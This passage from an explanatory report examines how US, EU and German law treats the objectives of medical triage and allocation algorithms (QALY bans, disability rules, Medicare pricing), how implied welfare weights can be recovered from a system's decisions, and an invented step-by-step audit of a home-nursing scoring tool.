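The ban also covers only disability, so if an American transplant centre adopted the British liver score, 84.57 would not stop the five-year limit from disadvantaging younger patients. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a tool that values B's life fully but underestimates B's chance of survival. The ban would be hard to apply to a language model, which may have no written measure, because someone would have to infer the discount from the model's decisions.

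### Disability and medical treatment

A companion regulation, 45 CFR 84.56, fills some of these gaps. It forbids denying or limiting treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, a judgement that the patient will be a burden on others, or a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less. A hospital also may not refuse to treat a disabled patient's separate condition if it would treat that condition in a similar patient without the disability.

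HHS confirmed in the preamble that this applies to crisis standards of care. It also extended nationwide much of what the complaint settlements had achieved state by state. A hospital may exclude everyone with a particular disability only if the treatment would be futile for all of them. It generally can't refuse ventilators to people with Down syndrome, for example, because ventilators work for many of them. Ranking patients by long-term life expectancy or expected use of resources can also violate the rules.

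Hospitals may still consider whether a patient will survive until discharge or shortly afterwards, but they may have to adjust the tools they use to predict it. For example, HHS mentions how the SOFA score treats people who cannot speak or move on command. HHS also discusses trials in which a patient keeps a ventilator only if they improve within a set time. Some disabled patients respond more slowly, so a hospital may have to give them longer.

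A similar problem can arise in transplant software that predicts whether patients will manage their own care after surgery. HHS explains that a centre could be discriminating if it assesses whether a patient with a developmental disability can manage that care without considering help from family or care workers. An algorithm trained only on how well patients cope alone could have the same flaw, even if it predicted that accurately.

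### Where the 2024 rule stands

Seventeen states sued over the rule in September 2024 and asked the court to declare Section 504 itself unconstitutional. They dropped that request in April 2025, according to the advocacy group DREDF. By 2026, the remaining states were mainly challenging the integration mandate, which requires serving disabled people in the community, where appropriate, instead of in institutions.

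In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that neither Section 504 nor the Americans with Disabilities Act imposed such a mandate on states. HHS and the last five states then settled. Their *Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) asked the court to strike the integration provisions and dismiss the other claims without prejudice, so the states can bring them again.

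The judge agreed on 23 September 2026. LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) lists the struck provisions, and neither 84.56 nor 84.57 is among them. DREDF also reports that the order left the rest of the 2024 rule unaffected. A separate HHS proposal would amend the department's Section 504 regulations so that gender dysphoria does not count as a disability, but it does not concern how hospitals value added years of life.

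The detailed guidance on triage is less secure than the ban, because most of it appears in the preamble. In April 2025, HHS announced that the preamble's language on gender dysphoria did not have "the force or effect of law". The same argument could weaken the preamble's statements about long-term survival and resource use, although a court might still find them persuasive.

### QALY thresholds in Medicare

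Congress restricted the use of QALYs in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, long before the 2024 rule. Section 1182(e), which the patient group AAFA (2023) quotes in a letter about the proposed rule, bars a federally established research institute from using dollars per QALY as a threshold for deciding which care is cost-effective or recommended. It also bars the health secretary from using QALYs as a threshold for coverage, payment or incentive programmes in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Both bans extend to similar measures that discount the value of a life because of disability.

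This does not stop a hospital from ranking its own patients by QALYs, which is one reason HHS describes 84.57 as broader. The word "threshold" is also open to interpretation. Suppose Medicare ranked drugs by cost per QALY and paid for them in order until its budget ran out. It would not have set a threshold, but the cost per QALY of the last drug it paid for would work like one.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices, protects more groups. When the government uses research comparing treatments, it must not value extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person less than extending the life of someone younger, nondisabled or not terminally ill. Kansteiner (2026) reports in *CMS makes it official, codifying Medicare drug price negotiations established under IRA* that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, codified the negotiation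 programme in November 2026.

It is less clear whether this wording also rules out counting life-years. If one drug gives a 75-year-old ten more years and another gives a 30-year-old forty, counting life-years gives the younger person's treatment four times the weight. This is a discount for age if equality applies to people, but not if it applies to years.

### Are foreign prices QALYs in disguise?

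A newer dispute concerns Medicare's Global Benchmark for Efficient Drug Pricing (GLOBE) scheme. Manufacturers of certain drugs will owe Medicare a rebate if their prices exceed a benchmark based on prices abroad. The 19 reference countries include Canada, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, and the scheme covers areas with a quarter of beneficiaries, according to *CMS Finalizes Mandatory GLOBE Model to Test Lower Part B Drug Costs* (Grossi, 2026). The final regulations, *Global Benchmark for Efficient Drug Pricing (GLOBE) Model* (CMS, 2026), took effect on 30 November 2026, and the scheme starts on 1 January 2027.

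The patient coalition PIPC (2026) argues that the proposed scheme appears to violate the Affordable Care Act's limits on QALYs. The Schaeffer Center's *GLOBE Model Comment Letter* (2026) objects that many foreign countries use QALYs, so Medicare would import values that Congress has rejected. A foreign health service with a limit on cost per QALY would pay less for a drug that extends disabled people's lives. If Medicare matched that service's prices, it would pay less for the drug too, even if it never calculated a QALY itself.

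HHS's 2024 preamble gives this objection some support, because it says that using the output of a discriminatory method can be as unlawful as using the method directly. But 84.57 applies to recipients of HHS money, and CMS is part of HHS. The Affordable Care Act's ban does apply to Medicare, but it concerns QALY thresholds, and a benchmark based on negotiated foreign prices is not obviously one. Some reference countries, including Germany, don't generally use QALYs to set prices. A rebate also doesn't prevent anyone from getting a drug, although lower prices could discourage companies from developing some treatments.

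PhRMA, the drug industry's main trade group, sued on 7 October. It argues that CMS exceeded its authority and raises concerns about the separation of powers, according to *PhRMA Sues to Block CMS Most Favored Nation Model for Part B* (Grossi, 2026). A court could decide those questions without ruling on QALYs.

### Duties on hospitals that use algorithms

Other laws regulate the use of algorithms without prohibiting any particular objective. In the United States, 45 CFR 92.210 forbids discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", which include both AI and paper flowcharts. The rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and covers discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability.

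Since 1 May 2025, hospitals and other covered organizations have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. A triage model that uses a patient's age and sex would clearly qualify. A hospital that searched only for such inputs could miss the American cost score, one of the best-documented cases of racial bias in health care, because the score did not use race. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to it.

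In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court struck down gender identity provisions of the wider Section 1557 rule on 22 October 2025 (LeadingAge, *HHS no longer enforcing prohibition against gender identity discrimination*, 2026). The other provisions remained in force, according to IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, along with systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services, including health care. High-risk systems are legal, but developers must manage their risks and check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Hospitals must assign trained people to oversee these systems, and public hospitals must usually assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them.

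The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the date that binds a hospital depends on the outcome of that proposal. In either case, the duties apply more to how a system is developed and used than to its goal. A developer could comply with them while using a carefully documented objective of maximizing QALYs, although European equality law might forbid the result.

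### Unequal effects without intent

An objective can disadvantage disabled people without discounting their lives or using disability as an input. American lawyers call such unintended effects disparate impact. The main protection against them in HHS's disability rules is 45 CFR 84.68(b)(8), which forbids eligibility criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" disabled people unless the criteria are necessary for the service. The September 2026 judgment did not remove this provision.

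HHS applied this test when it argued against ranking patients by long-term survival during a crisis. Such rankings tend to screen out disabled people, and survival years later has little to do with managing a temporary shortage. This reasoning is less convincing for organ transplants, because the shortage of organs is permanent and a transplant service has a better case that it needs to know how long each organ will help.

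In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's plan to limit Medicaid patients to 14 days in hospital a year. About 27 per cent of disabled patients who used hospital services needed more than 14 days, compared with 8 per cent of other patients. The Court assumed that Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers some unintentional discrimination, but found that disabled patients still had meaningful access to the same 14 days as everyone else.

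*Choate* resembles the dispute over ventilator days because some disabled patients need more time to get the same benefit. A hospital could cite the case to defend a uniform time limit, but it would have more difficulty defending an objective that lowers a patient's priority before treatment starts, since that patient may get no access at all. Appeals courts also disagree about how far Section 504 goes. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit ruled that it does not cover disparate impact, while in 2020 the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim based on lack of meaningful access.

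Federal enforcement has weakened since President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025, telling agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. The order cannot repeal a statute, and the Justice Department's repeal did not remove HHS's rule against screening out disabled people.

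The retreat matters especially for racial bias because patients depend on federal agencies to enforce the Title VI disparate-impact regulations. The Supreme Court decided in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce them. Someone disadvantaged by a score like the American cost algorithm, which was not designed to harm Black patients, may therefore have little recourse under Title VI.

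The federal retreat on disability has so far been clearest on integration. NPR's *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026) reports that the Justice Department declined to defend the rules in the Texas case. Although that decision did not concern disparate impact, it shows that an administration that changes its position can decline to defend an existing regulation in court.

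### Germany's duty to legislate

Germany's Basic Law forbids disadvantaging anyone because of disability. During the pandemic, a group of disabled and chronically ill people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that parliament had done nothing to protect them in case intensive care ran short. Doctors were relying on professional guidelines that treated frailty and serious additional illnesses as signs of a poor outlook.

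On 16 December 2021, the court ruled that parliament had violated the constitution by failing to act. The judges feared that doctors might wrongly treat a disability as a sign that a patient was less likely to survive. They did not object to ranking patients by their chance of surviving the current illness, and they left parliament considerable freedom to choose how to protect disabled people.

Parliament responded in 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. Doctors had to choose between patients by their current, short-term chance of survival, and could consider other illnesses only if these greatly reduced that chance. They could not consider disability, age, frailty or quality of life. The law also banned them from freeing a place for someone with a better chance by withdrawing treatment that was still working and that the patient still wanted. This protected patients already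 in intensive care, but more people could die if later arrivals were more likely to survive.

Intensive care and emergency doctors challenged the law, and on 23 September 2025 the court struck down its triage rules because the federal parliament lacked the power to make them. The rules restricted doctors' professional freedom, and the federal government's power to fight infectious diseases did not include deciding how hospitals should distribute care during a pandemic. The court did not decide that short-term survival was the wrong objective or that disabled people no longer needed protection. Germany's 16 states became mainly responsible for writing new rules, and could in principle choose different ones.

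## How can the weights be recovered from a system's decisions?

As in the earlier example of a programme for poor households, a system may favour a group because its members gain more, or because it gives the same gain more weight when it goes to them. An analyst who knows how much each person stood to gain can tell these explanations apart.

### Comparing patients at the cutoff

Suppose a hospital measures gain as the increase in a patient's chance of survival. It admits patients from group one if their expected gain is at least 0.20, but patients from group two only if theirs is at least 0.30. Patients exactly at the cutoff are only just worth admitting, so weight × gain must be the same at both cutoffs:

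w₁ × 0.20 = w₂ × 0.30
w₂ ÷ w₁ = 0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 2/3

The implied weight on group two is therefore two-thirds of the weight on group one, so saving three people from group two counts as much as saving two from group one.

This calculation assumes that every patient uses the same amount of bed time. If group-two patients stayed 50 per cent longer, a hospital trying to save the most lives per bed-day would set these cutoffs, because 0.30 ÷ 1.5 = 0.20. The weight per life saved would still be two-thirds, but the longer stays would explain it.

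Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, give a more general rule. They ask which welfare weights would make an algorithm's decisions the best possible ones. If c is the cost of treating a person, then

- weight > c ÷ gain for anyone the algorithm treats
- weight < c ÷ gain for anyone it refuses
- weight = c ÷ gain for anyone exactly at the cutoff

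The smaller the gain of someone at the cutoff, the larger the weight needed to justify treating them. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* describes the same inverse relationship. Decisions far from the cutoff reveal much less about the weights. For example, if the hospital admits a group-two patient with a gain of 0.60, that patient's weight could be anything above a third of group one's.

Kasy and Abebe want to recover the weights because common fairness tests take the decision maker's goal for granted. These tests check whether people with equal "merit" get equal treatment, where merit means whatever the decision maker wants more of. An employer who hired purely for profit and could perfectly predict each applicant's productivity would pass. Knowing the implied weights allows people to criticize the goal itself. Kasy and Abebe also propose using the weights to measure how much power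 different people have over an algorithm's design.

Analysts often use simpler comparisons, such as how many people the system selects from each group or how much those people gain on average. Both can completely miss an unequal weight. In this invented example, the hospital applies the two cutoffs to five patients from each group.

| | Expected gains | Patients admitted | Average gain of those admitted |
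|---|---|---|---|
| Group one (cutoff 0.20) | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.60 | 3 of 5 | 0.35 |
| Group two (cutoff 0.30) | 0.10, 0.28, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 3 of 5 | 0.35 |

The groups look equal on both measures, but the hospital turned away a group-two patient with a gain of 0.28 and admitted two group-one patients who would gain less. An analyst who didn't know the cutoffs could use these ten decisions to bound the weight on group two relative to group one. The hospital admitted a group-two patient with a gain of 0.30 and refused a group-one patient with a gain of 0.15, so the weight is at least 0.15 ÷ 0.30, or 0.5. It also refused the group-two patient with a gain of 0.28 and admitted a group-one patient with a gain of 0.20, so the weight is at most 0.20 ÷ 0.28, or about 0.71.

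Averages can also suggest unequal treatment where there is none. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) describes a lender that approves everyone who is at least 50 per cent likely to repay. Among borrowers, 71 per cent of one group repay and 64 per cent of the other, because more people in the first group are well above the cutoff. Someone who compared only repayment rates would wrongly conclude that the first group had faced a stricter standard. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) uses data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and reports that the problem can produce misleading results in practice.

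Gaebler and Goel combine the two simple comparisons. They prove that if a group has a lower approval rate and its approved members succeed more often, it faced a higher cutoff. Their main assumption is that as the predicted chance of success rises, the share of people who belong to that group either keeps rising or keeps falling. This was approximately true in their data on lending, law school and criminal justice. Their test doesn't require an estimate of each person's chance of success, which makes it much easier to use. But it shows only which group faced the higher cutoff, not how much higher it was, and it would find nothing in the hospital example because the groups' rates and averages are equal.

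### Fitting weights to a whole ranking

Most real systems consider many traits at once, and their decisions may affect several outcomes. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight developed a method for such cases in *What Do Policies Value?* (2025, first published as a draft in 2022). They applied it to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20. Within poor villages, the programme ranked households by a poverty score based on characteristics such as income, occupation and housing.

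The first step is to estimate how much each household would gain. The government introduced the programme in 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and made another 186 wait until 2000. The researchers compared the two sets of villages to estimate how the payments affected consumption, children's sick days and missed days of school. They let these effects vary with a household's traits, including whether its head was indigenous and how many women aged 20 to 34 lived there.

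They then combined the effects into a single benefit for household i:

bᵢ = λ₁ × (change in log consumption) + λ₂ × (change in sick days) + λ₃ × (change in missed school days) + a

Each λ is the value the policy places on an outcome. The constant a is the value of making the payment regardless of its measured effects, and the researchers set it to 1 to fix the scale. Consumption enters as a logarithm, so an extra 100 pesos counts for more in a poorer household even before any welfare weight is applied.

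The weight depends on the household's traits:

wᵢ = g₁^x₁ × g₂^x₂ × g₃^x₃ × …

Each x is a trait, such as household size, and each additional unit of that trait multiplies the weight by g. If g is 1.11 for household size, a family of six has 1.11², or about 1.23, times the weight of an otherwise similar family of four.

Finally, the model assumes that the programme ranked households by wᵢ × bᵢ + εᵢ. The error εᵢ covers both mistakes in the ranking and mistakes in the estimated gains. With a standard assumption about how these errors are distributed, the chance that household i takes the next place in the ranking is

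P(i is next) = e^(wᵢbᵢ) ÷ Σₖ e^(wₖbₖ)

The sum covers household i and every household ranked below it. Multiplying these chances for all the places gives the likelihood of the whole ranking, and a computer searches for the values of λ and g that maximize it. This type of model is an ordinal logit.

Suppose a programme ranks three households in the order A, B, C, with benefits of 1, 2 and 0. Only B belongs to group two. If everyone has a weight of 1, the likelihood of that order is 0.24 × 0.88, or about 0.22. If group two's weight is 0.5, the likelihood rises to 0.42 × 0.73, or about 0.31. The lower weight fits better because the programme put B second although B had the most to gain. Three households provide only weak evidence, but the PROGRESA ranking included 7,767 households.

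The full method also needs at least one trait that affects how much households gain but not how much weight they get. Otherwise, an analyst could assume that the payment was worth the same to everyone and attribute the entire ranking to weights. Björkegren and colleagues used the detailed mix of ages and sexes in each household. They reasoned that policymakers were unlikely to care more about a child because of how many young women lived in the same house. The data can't prove this assumption, so anyone who rejects it has good reason to doubt the weights.

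### What the PROGRESA ranking implied

The table shows how much each trait multiplied a household's weight, using figures converted from the published estimates. The first column of figures gives the weights that would explain the 1999 ranking if every household had gained equally. The second accounts for differences in how much households gained.

| Trait | 1999 ranking, assuming equal gains | 1999 ranking, using estimated gains | 2003 ranking, using estimated gains | Residents' survey, 2023 |
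|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous head of household | 1.83 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One more person | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Head finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

Indigenous households ranked higher than similar households, but the payments also raised their consumption by more. Once the researchers accounted for these larger gains, the implied weight on indigenous households was about 16 per cent lower than on others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 20 per cent lower. In the 2022 draft, Björkegren and colleagues had used a slightly smaller sample and predicted the gains with a machine-learning method, and estimated the weight at 11.7 per cent lower.

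The lower weight is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. It became slightly positive when the researchers entered consumption in pesos instead of as a logarithm, and when they used the list of eligible households instead of the full ranking. In both cases it was still smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking alone would imply. So there is good evidence that larger gains explain much of the priority for indigenous households, but only weak evidence that the programme gave their welfare less weight.

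The ranking gave more weight to poorer and larger households. In the published version, the weight falls by about 0.19 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra income and rises by about 11 per cent for each additional person. The draft's figures were 0.14 and 5.7 per cent. The direction is the same in both, but the household-size estimate nearly doubled, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

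The researchers also asked 429 Mexican residents to choose between payments to two households that differed in one trait. Someone who is indifferent between 100 pesos for an indigenous household and 107 pesos for another household gives the indigenous household a weight of 1.07, which was about the median answer. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, presents the difference between this answer and the 1999 ranking as a mismatch that policymakers could correct. The government had already revised the score in 2003, and the new implied weight on indigenous households was close to what residents wanted 20 years later.

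The survey is a fairly weak benchmark, though. It took place 24 years after the ranking, and an earlier survey of 315 residents in 2021 had given the opposite result. The earlier survey's estimated weight was about 6 per cent lower for indigenous households, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out equal weights. Residents also cared much less about the education of the head of the household than the ranking implied.

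The same method estimates the policy's implied value for each outcome. About 55 per cent of the total came from making the payment at all, about 45 per cent from higher consumption and less than 1 per cent from health and schooling. The small share for health and schooling is surprising because the programme's documents emphasized children's health and education. However, households decide how to spend the money, so a λ near zero may mean only that the policy's implied value for an outcome matched the value parents placed on it. The payments also had almost no average effect on missed school days in this sample.

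### Giving more weight to whoever is worse off

The weights in the PROGRESA model depend on fixed traits such as household size. A decision maker may also want to give more weight to whoever would otherwise end up worst off. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, try to recover both kinds of weight from past choices. They assume that the decision maker scores each option with a weighted power mean:

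M = (w₁u₁^p + w₂u₂^p + … + wₙuₙ^p)^(1/p)

Here u is a person's utility, meaning how well off that person would be under the option, and w is that person's weight. The weights add up to 1. The exponent p controls how much the score depends on people who are badly off. The formula doesn't work at p = 0, so the score there is u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂ × … × uₙ^wₙ, a weighted form of Nash welfare.

Suppose two people have equal weights. Option X would leave them with utilities of 9 and 1, and option Y would leave both with 4.

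| Exponent p | Score of X | Score of Y | Value of a small gain at utility 1, relative to the same gain at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 4 | 81 |
| −∞ | 1 | 4 | Only the worst-off person counts |

At p = 1 the decision maker cares only about the total and chooses X. At p = 1/2 the two options tie, and at any lower exponent it chooses Y. Exponents above 1 would favour people who are already well off. A small gain for someone with utility u counts in proportion to w × u^(p−1), so two people with the same w can have very different influence on the score.

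Pardeshi and colleagues fit the exponent p and the weights to a series of choices between two options, assuming that the decision maker makes more mistakes when the scores are close. They tested this with the estimated utilities of 18 people involved in a US food-donation charity, including donors, volunteers and recipients. They set p and the weights, simulated the choices, and checked whether the method could recover the numbers they had used. It generally did better with more choices and fewer mistakes. This is good evidence that the method works if a decision maker uses a power mean, but because the choices were simulated, it isn't evidence of what the charity values.

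Negative exponents were harder to recover, probably because different exponents can lead to the same choice. In the table, X loses to Y at 0, −1 and −∞, so an analyst couldn't use that choice to tell these exponents apart. The analyst would need options for which the winner changes within that range.

A British survey suggests what a realistic exponent might be. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked 2,068 adults how important it was to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point on a scale from 0 to 10. If raising it from 2 to 3 was worth 100, the median answer for raising it from 9 to 10 was 49. Their main estimate corresponds to an exponent of about 0.52. With that exponent, most people would be nearly indifferent between X and Y if the utilities were life satisfaction scores.

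That estimate depends on how the researchers asked the question. People who found the question very difficult showed no extra concern for the worse off, so the true exponent may be lower. Another British study, which used gambles instead of direct questions, found much stronger aversion to inequality. By comparison, most of the 20 language models in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) favoured total output even when this led to severe inequality, a preference closer to p = 1.

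A single exponent may also be too simple. If everyone's utility falls to a tenth of its former level, a power mean ranks the options the same way. But a planner might reasonably choose Y in normal times and, in a crisis, prefer utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.4, because the total matters more when there is very little. No fixed p fits both choices. Echenique and colleagues propose welfare functions in which aversion to inequality can rise or fall with the amount at stake.

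### What can distort an implied weight

All these methods use estimates of people's gains or utilities, so errors in those estimates can look like favouritism. The methods differ in this way from questioning language models to get exchange rates.

Leaving out an outcome can distort the weights, because the analysis then treats that outcome as worthless. When Björkegren and colleagues left consumption out of the PROGRESA model, the weights were close to those for the ranking alone, so the programme again seemed to favour indigenous households. A hospital that maximizes life-years, as in the earlier ventilator example, will seem to favour young patients if the analyst counts only lives.

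Analysts also need to know how much the people who were refused would have gained. Even with PROGRESA's experiment, the researchers had to extrapolate to the 14 per cent of households ineligible for payments, although leaving them out gave broadly similar results. Hospitals rarely assign intensive care beds at random, so their records are less informative. Suppose doctors turn away patients who look too frail to benefit, but don't record how frail they look. An analyst who assumes that these patients would have gained as much as the admitted ones will overestimate what they lost. If such patients are more common in group two, the analyst will infer too low a weight for that group.

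An analysis that leaves out a trait can wrongly attribute that trait's effect to another. For example, a system might give disabled patients a weight of 0.5 and everyone else 1, regardless of income. If 60 per cent of poor patients are disabled, compared with 20 per cent of the rest, the average weight is 0.7 for poor patients and 0.9 for the rest. An analyst who left out disability would conclude that the system counts poor patients for roughly a fifth less. Including every available trait doesn't fully solve the problem, because the effects of traits that usually occur together are hard to separate.

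Some relevant traits may not be in any database. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a policymaker who favours needy households in ways the data don't capture. If those households also spend more of the money on food, the method may wrongly indicate that the policymaker values food spending and weights everyone equally.

Even an accurate implied weight doesn't prove that the system's designers intended it. PROGRESA classified households as poor or not poor by income, approximated that classification from other characteristics, and let communities review the list. None of these steps used an estimate of how much each household would gain, so the weight on indigenous households was probably a side effect.

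The hospital's weight of two-thirds could also be an accident. Suppose the hospital tries to admit everyone with a gain of at least 0.20, but its score underestimates group two's gains by a third. A group-two patient then needs a true gain of 0.30 to get a bed, as if the hospital had deliberately set a higher cutoff for that group. Correcting the score would remove the difference only if it was accidental.

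## How should an objective be audited, step by step?

An implied weight can show that a system counts one group's gains for less, but not which part of the objective is responsible or whether anyone would defend it. An eight-step audit can answer both questions.

In an invented example, a health service has 3,000 places on a home-nursing programme and 10,000 patients who recently left hospital with a chronic illness. Software scores every patient, and the 3,000 with the highest scores get a place.

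### 1. Write the objective as one equation

The service describes its software as choosing the patients who will benefit most. The code does something narrower:

score = predicted hospital days avoided in the next year ÷ predicted nursing hours

The unit is a hospital day, the horizon is one year and the cost term is nursing time. The code also caps the predicted days avoided at 30 and leaves out 400 people who live in care homes, which gives them a weight of zero.

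The auditor has to decide how much of the system to treat as part of the objective. The usual mistake is to copy the main formula and miss the caps and filters around it. For the British liver score, NHS Blood and Transplant's 2025 policy supplements the basic formula by ranking only patients within 20 kg of the donor's weight and using a random draw to send 10 per cent of livers to a separate list for certain conditions called variant syndromes. An auditor who wrote out the equation would also have found the five-year limit, which the policy omits.

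### 2. List everyone the decisions affect

The list should include people who never appear in the ranking, such as the care-home residents, and people whose group membership the records miss. In the example, the records mark patients as disabled only if a doctor once entered a diagnosis code, which identifies 200 of the 10,000 patients. The auditor phones 500 patients at random, and 60 of them report a disability, which suggests a total of about 1,200. Comparing the 200 with everyone else would put about 1,000 disabled people in the wrong group. At this step, the auditor chooses whose definition of disability to use.

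Collecting more data on a missing group may not help if the target is wrong. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, deliberately damaged the training data in seven datasets and tested the resulting models on undamaged data. A model trained on the original chest X-rays detected disease about equally often in sick men and sick women. Removing every woman from the training data opened a gap of 6 percentage points. Keeping the women but recording a fifth of the sick ones as healthy opened a gap of 9 points, and recording all the sick women as healthy opened a gap of 48 points. In most of the other datasets, too, wrong labels did more harm than missing people.

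For the liver score, the list would have included young adults, cancer patients and people whose doctors never referred them for a transplant.

### How much 200 patients can show

Small groups make selection rates hard to interpret. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the selection rate and n is the number of people. For a rate of 30 per cent among 200 disabled patients, the margin is about 6 percentage points either way. For the other 9,800 patients it is less than 1 point.

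In the example, 50 of the 200 disabled patients get a place (25 per cent), compared with 2,950 of the others (30.1 per cent). Those are the true rates for this year's patients, but a rule that treats the groups alike could have produced the 5-point gap by chance. The gap is still large enough to matter, so a finding of "no significant difference" is not evidence of fairness.

Halving the margin requires four times as many people, so a margin of 2 points would require about 2,000 disabled patients. Pooling several years of decisions helps if the software has stayed the same. Identifying all 1,200 disabled patients would cut the margin to 2.6 points.

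The liver scheme has this problem with its youngest adults. In its ninety-month review, NHS Blood and Transplant tested whether the share of patients who received a transplant within a year had changed over time. It had changed significantly in every age group except 17 to 24. Patients in that group have the most years to lose, but 56 per cent of the group's counts were below five, and the review advises caution about the result.

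### 3. Test who can reach the top

A reach test avoids the small-group problem because it uses made-up patients. The auditor enters the most severe case the software will accept from each group and checks whether its score reaches the cutoff. In the example, the cutoff is 0.8, the score of the patient who gets the last place.

| Nursing hours needed | Highest possible score | Days avoided needed for a place |
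|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 16 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 24 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 32 (the software's maximum is 30) |

Fifty of the 200 disabled patients need two nurses at every visit, which takes 40 hours. None of them can get a place, however ill they are. The other 150 received all 50 places, a rate of 33 per cent, so the average for all 200 did not show that one subgroup was completely excluded.

Knowing where to look also makes the statistics much clearer. If each of these 50 patients had a 30 per cent chance of a place, the probability that all of them would miss out would be less than one in 50 million. This calculation is most convincing when the auditor has listed the subgroup in advance, because anyone who searches through dozens of subgroups will find a few odd results by chance.

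The auditor has to decide what counts as reaching the top, and a yes-or-no answer is too crude. The liver service could rebut the claim that under-45s never got priority just by counting young recipients. The last column of the table is more informative because it shows how much a patient has to gain to get a place. For the liver score, the equivalent is how ill a 30-year-old has to be to score as high as a 60-year-old.

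### 4. Change one fact about a patient

A paired-case test gives the system two cases that differ in one personal attribute. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a version for real decisions. The auditor resets a person's protected characteristics to those of the favoured group, recalculates the score and flags the case if the decision changes. Sorting the flagged cases by the size of the change shows the organization which decisions to review first.

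In the nursing example, the auditor copies 500 records and adds to each copy a stable learning disability, which should hardly affect the benefit of home nursing. Changing only the diagnosis code alters 5 decisions and misses most of the effect. When the auditor also adds indirect clues, such as appointments at a day centre and a support worker as the contact person, 40 decisions change, 32 against the version with the disability and 8 in its favour, a net gap of 4.8 percentage points.

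The main choice is which attributes and clues to change. Someone also has to check that the edits don't change the medical facts. Guerra-Adames and colleagues had two people, one of them an emergency doctor, review 750 records in which a language model had swapped the patient's sex. The reviewers disagreed about 8 records and classed none as a failed edit.

A gap in this test does not prove that the target is biased. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows mathematically that a model trained on an unbiased target can still produce such a gap. Suppose patients who attend a day centre have shorter hospital stays for some unrelated reason. The software may then lower the score of anyone with a day-centre appointment, and a better target would not necessarily stop it.

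Scoring the same patient with and without cancer would have exposed the error in the liver score that kept cancer patients from getting livers. Narayanan and colleagues compare this error to one in an older model, which rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Asthmatic patients in the data did have lower risk, but only because hospitals sent them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Changing only the patient's age would probably also have revealed the liver score's preference for older patients.

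### 5. Rank the same people by other targets

The auditor next ranks the same patients by other defensible targets. These should be chosen before seeing the results, since otherwise the auditor can pick whichever comparison makes the system look good or bad.

| Target | Disabled patients with a place (of 200) | Patients needing two nurses (of 50) | Patients over 80 (of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days avoided per nursing hour, one year | 50 | 0 | 640 |
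| Days avoided, one year | 64 | 15 | 660 |
| Days avoided per nursing hour, three years | 49 | 0 | 450 |
| Deaths avoided, one year | 62 | 14 | 820 |

Removing the cost term mainly helps disabled patients, while lengthening the horizon mainly hurts the oldest. The table shows who gains from each choice, but not which target is right. An auditor who checked only the correlation between the rankings could miss these effects, because 50 patients hardly affect a correlation across 10,000.

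One alternative for livers is to rank patients by severity of illness. The Eurotransplant region has done this since 2006 with a score based on three blood measurements, according to *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*. Another alternative is to use a longer time horizon, as in *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, which compares the life expectancy of patients who did and did not receive a liver.

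| Age | Years with a transplant | Years without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 12.57 | 7.64 | 4.93 |
| 30–49 | 12.24 | 5.81 | 6.43 |
| 50–69 | 11.11 | 4.81 | 6.30 |
| 70 and over | 6.49 | 2.82 | 3.67 |

The five-year score favours older patients, but here the two middle groups gain about the same. The youngest adults gain less than either because they live longer without a transplant. However, these figures also count survival only up to a fixed limit, which probably reduces the youngest group's gain the most, and patients who received livers may have differed from those who did not. The comparison is good evidence that the horizon affects the age ranking, but it does not establish how a lifetime score would rank the groups.

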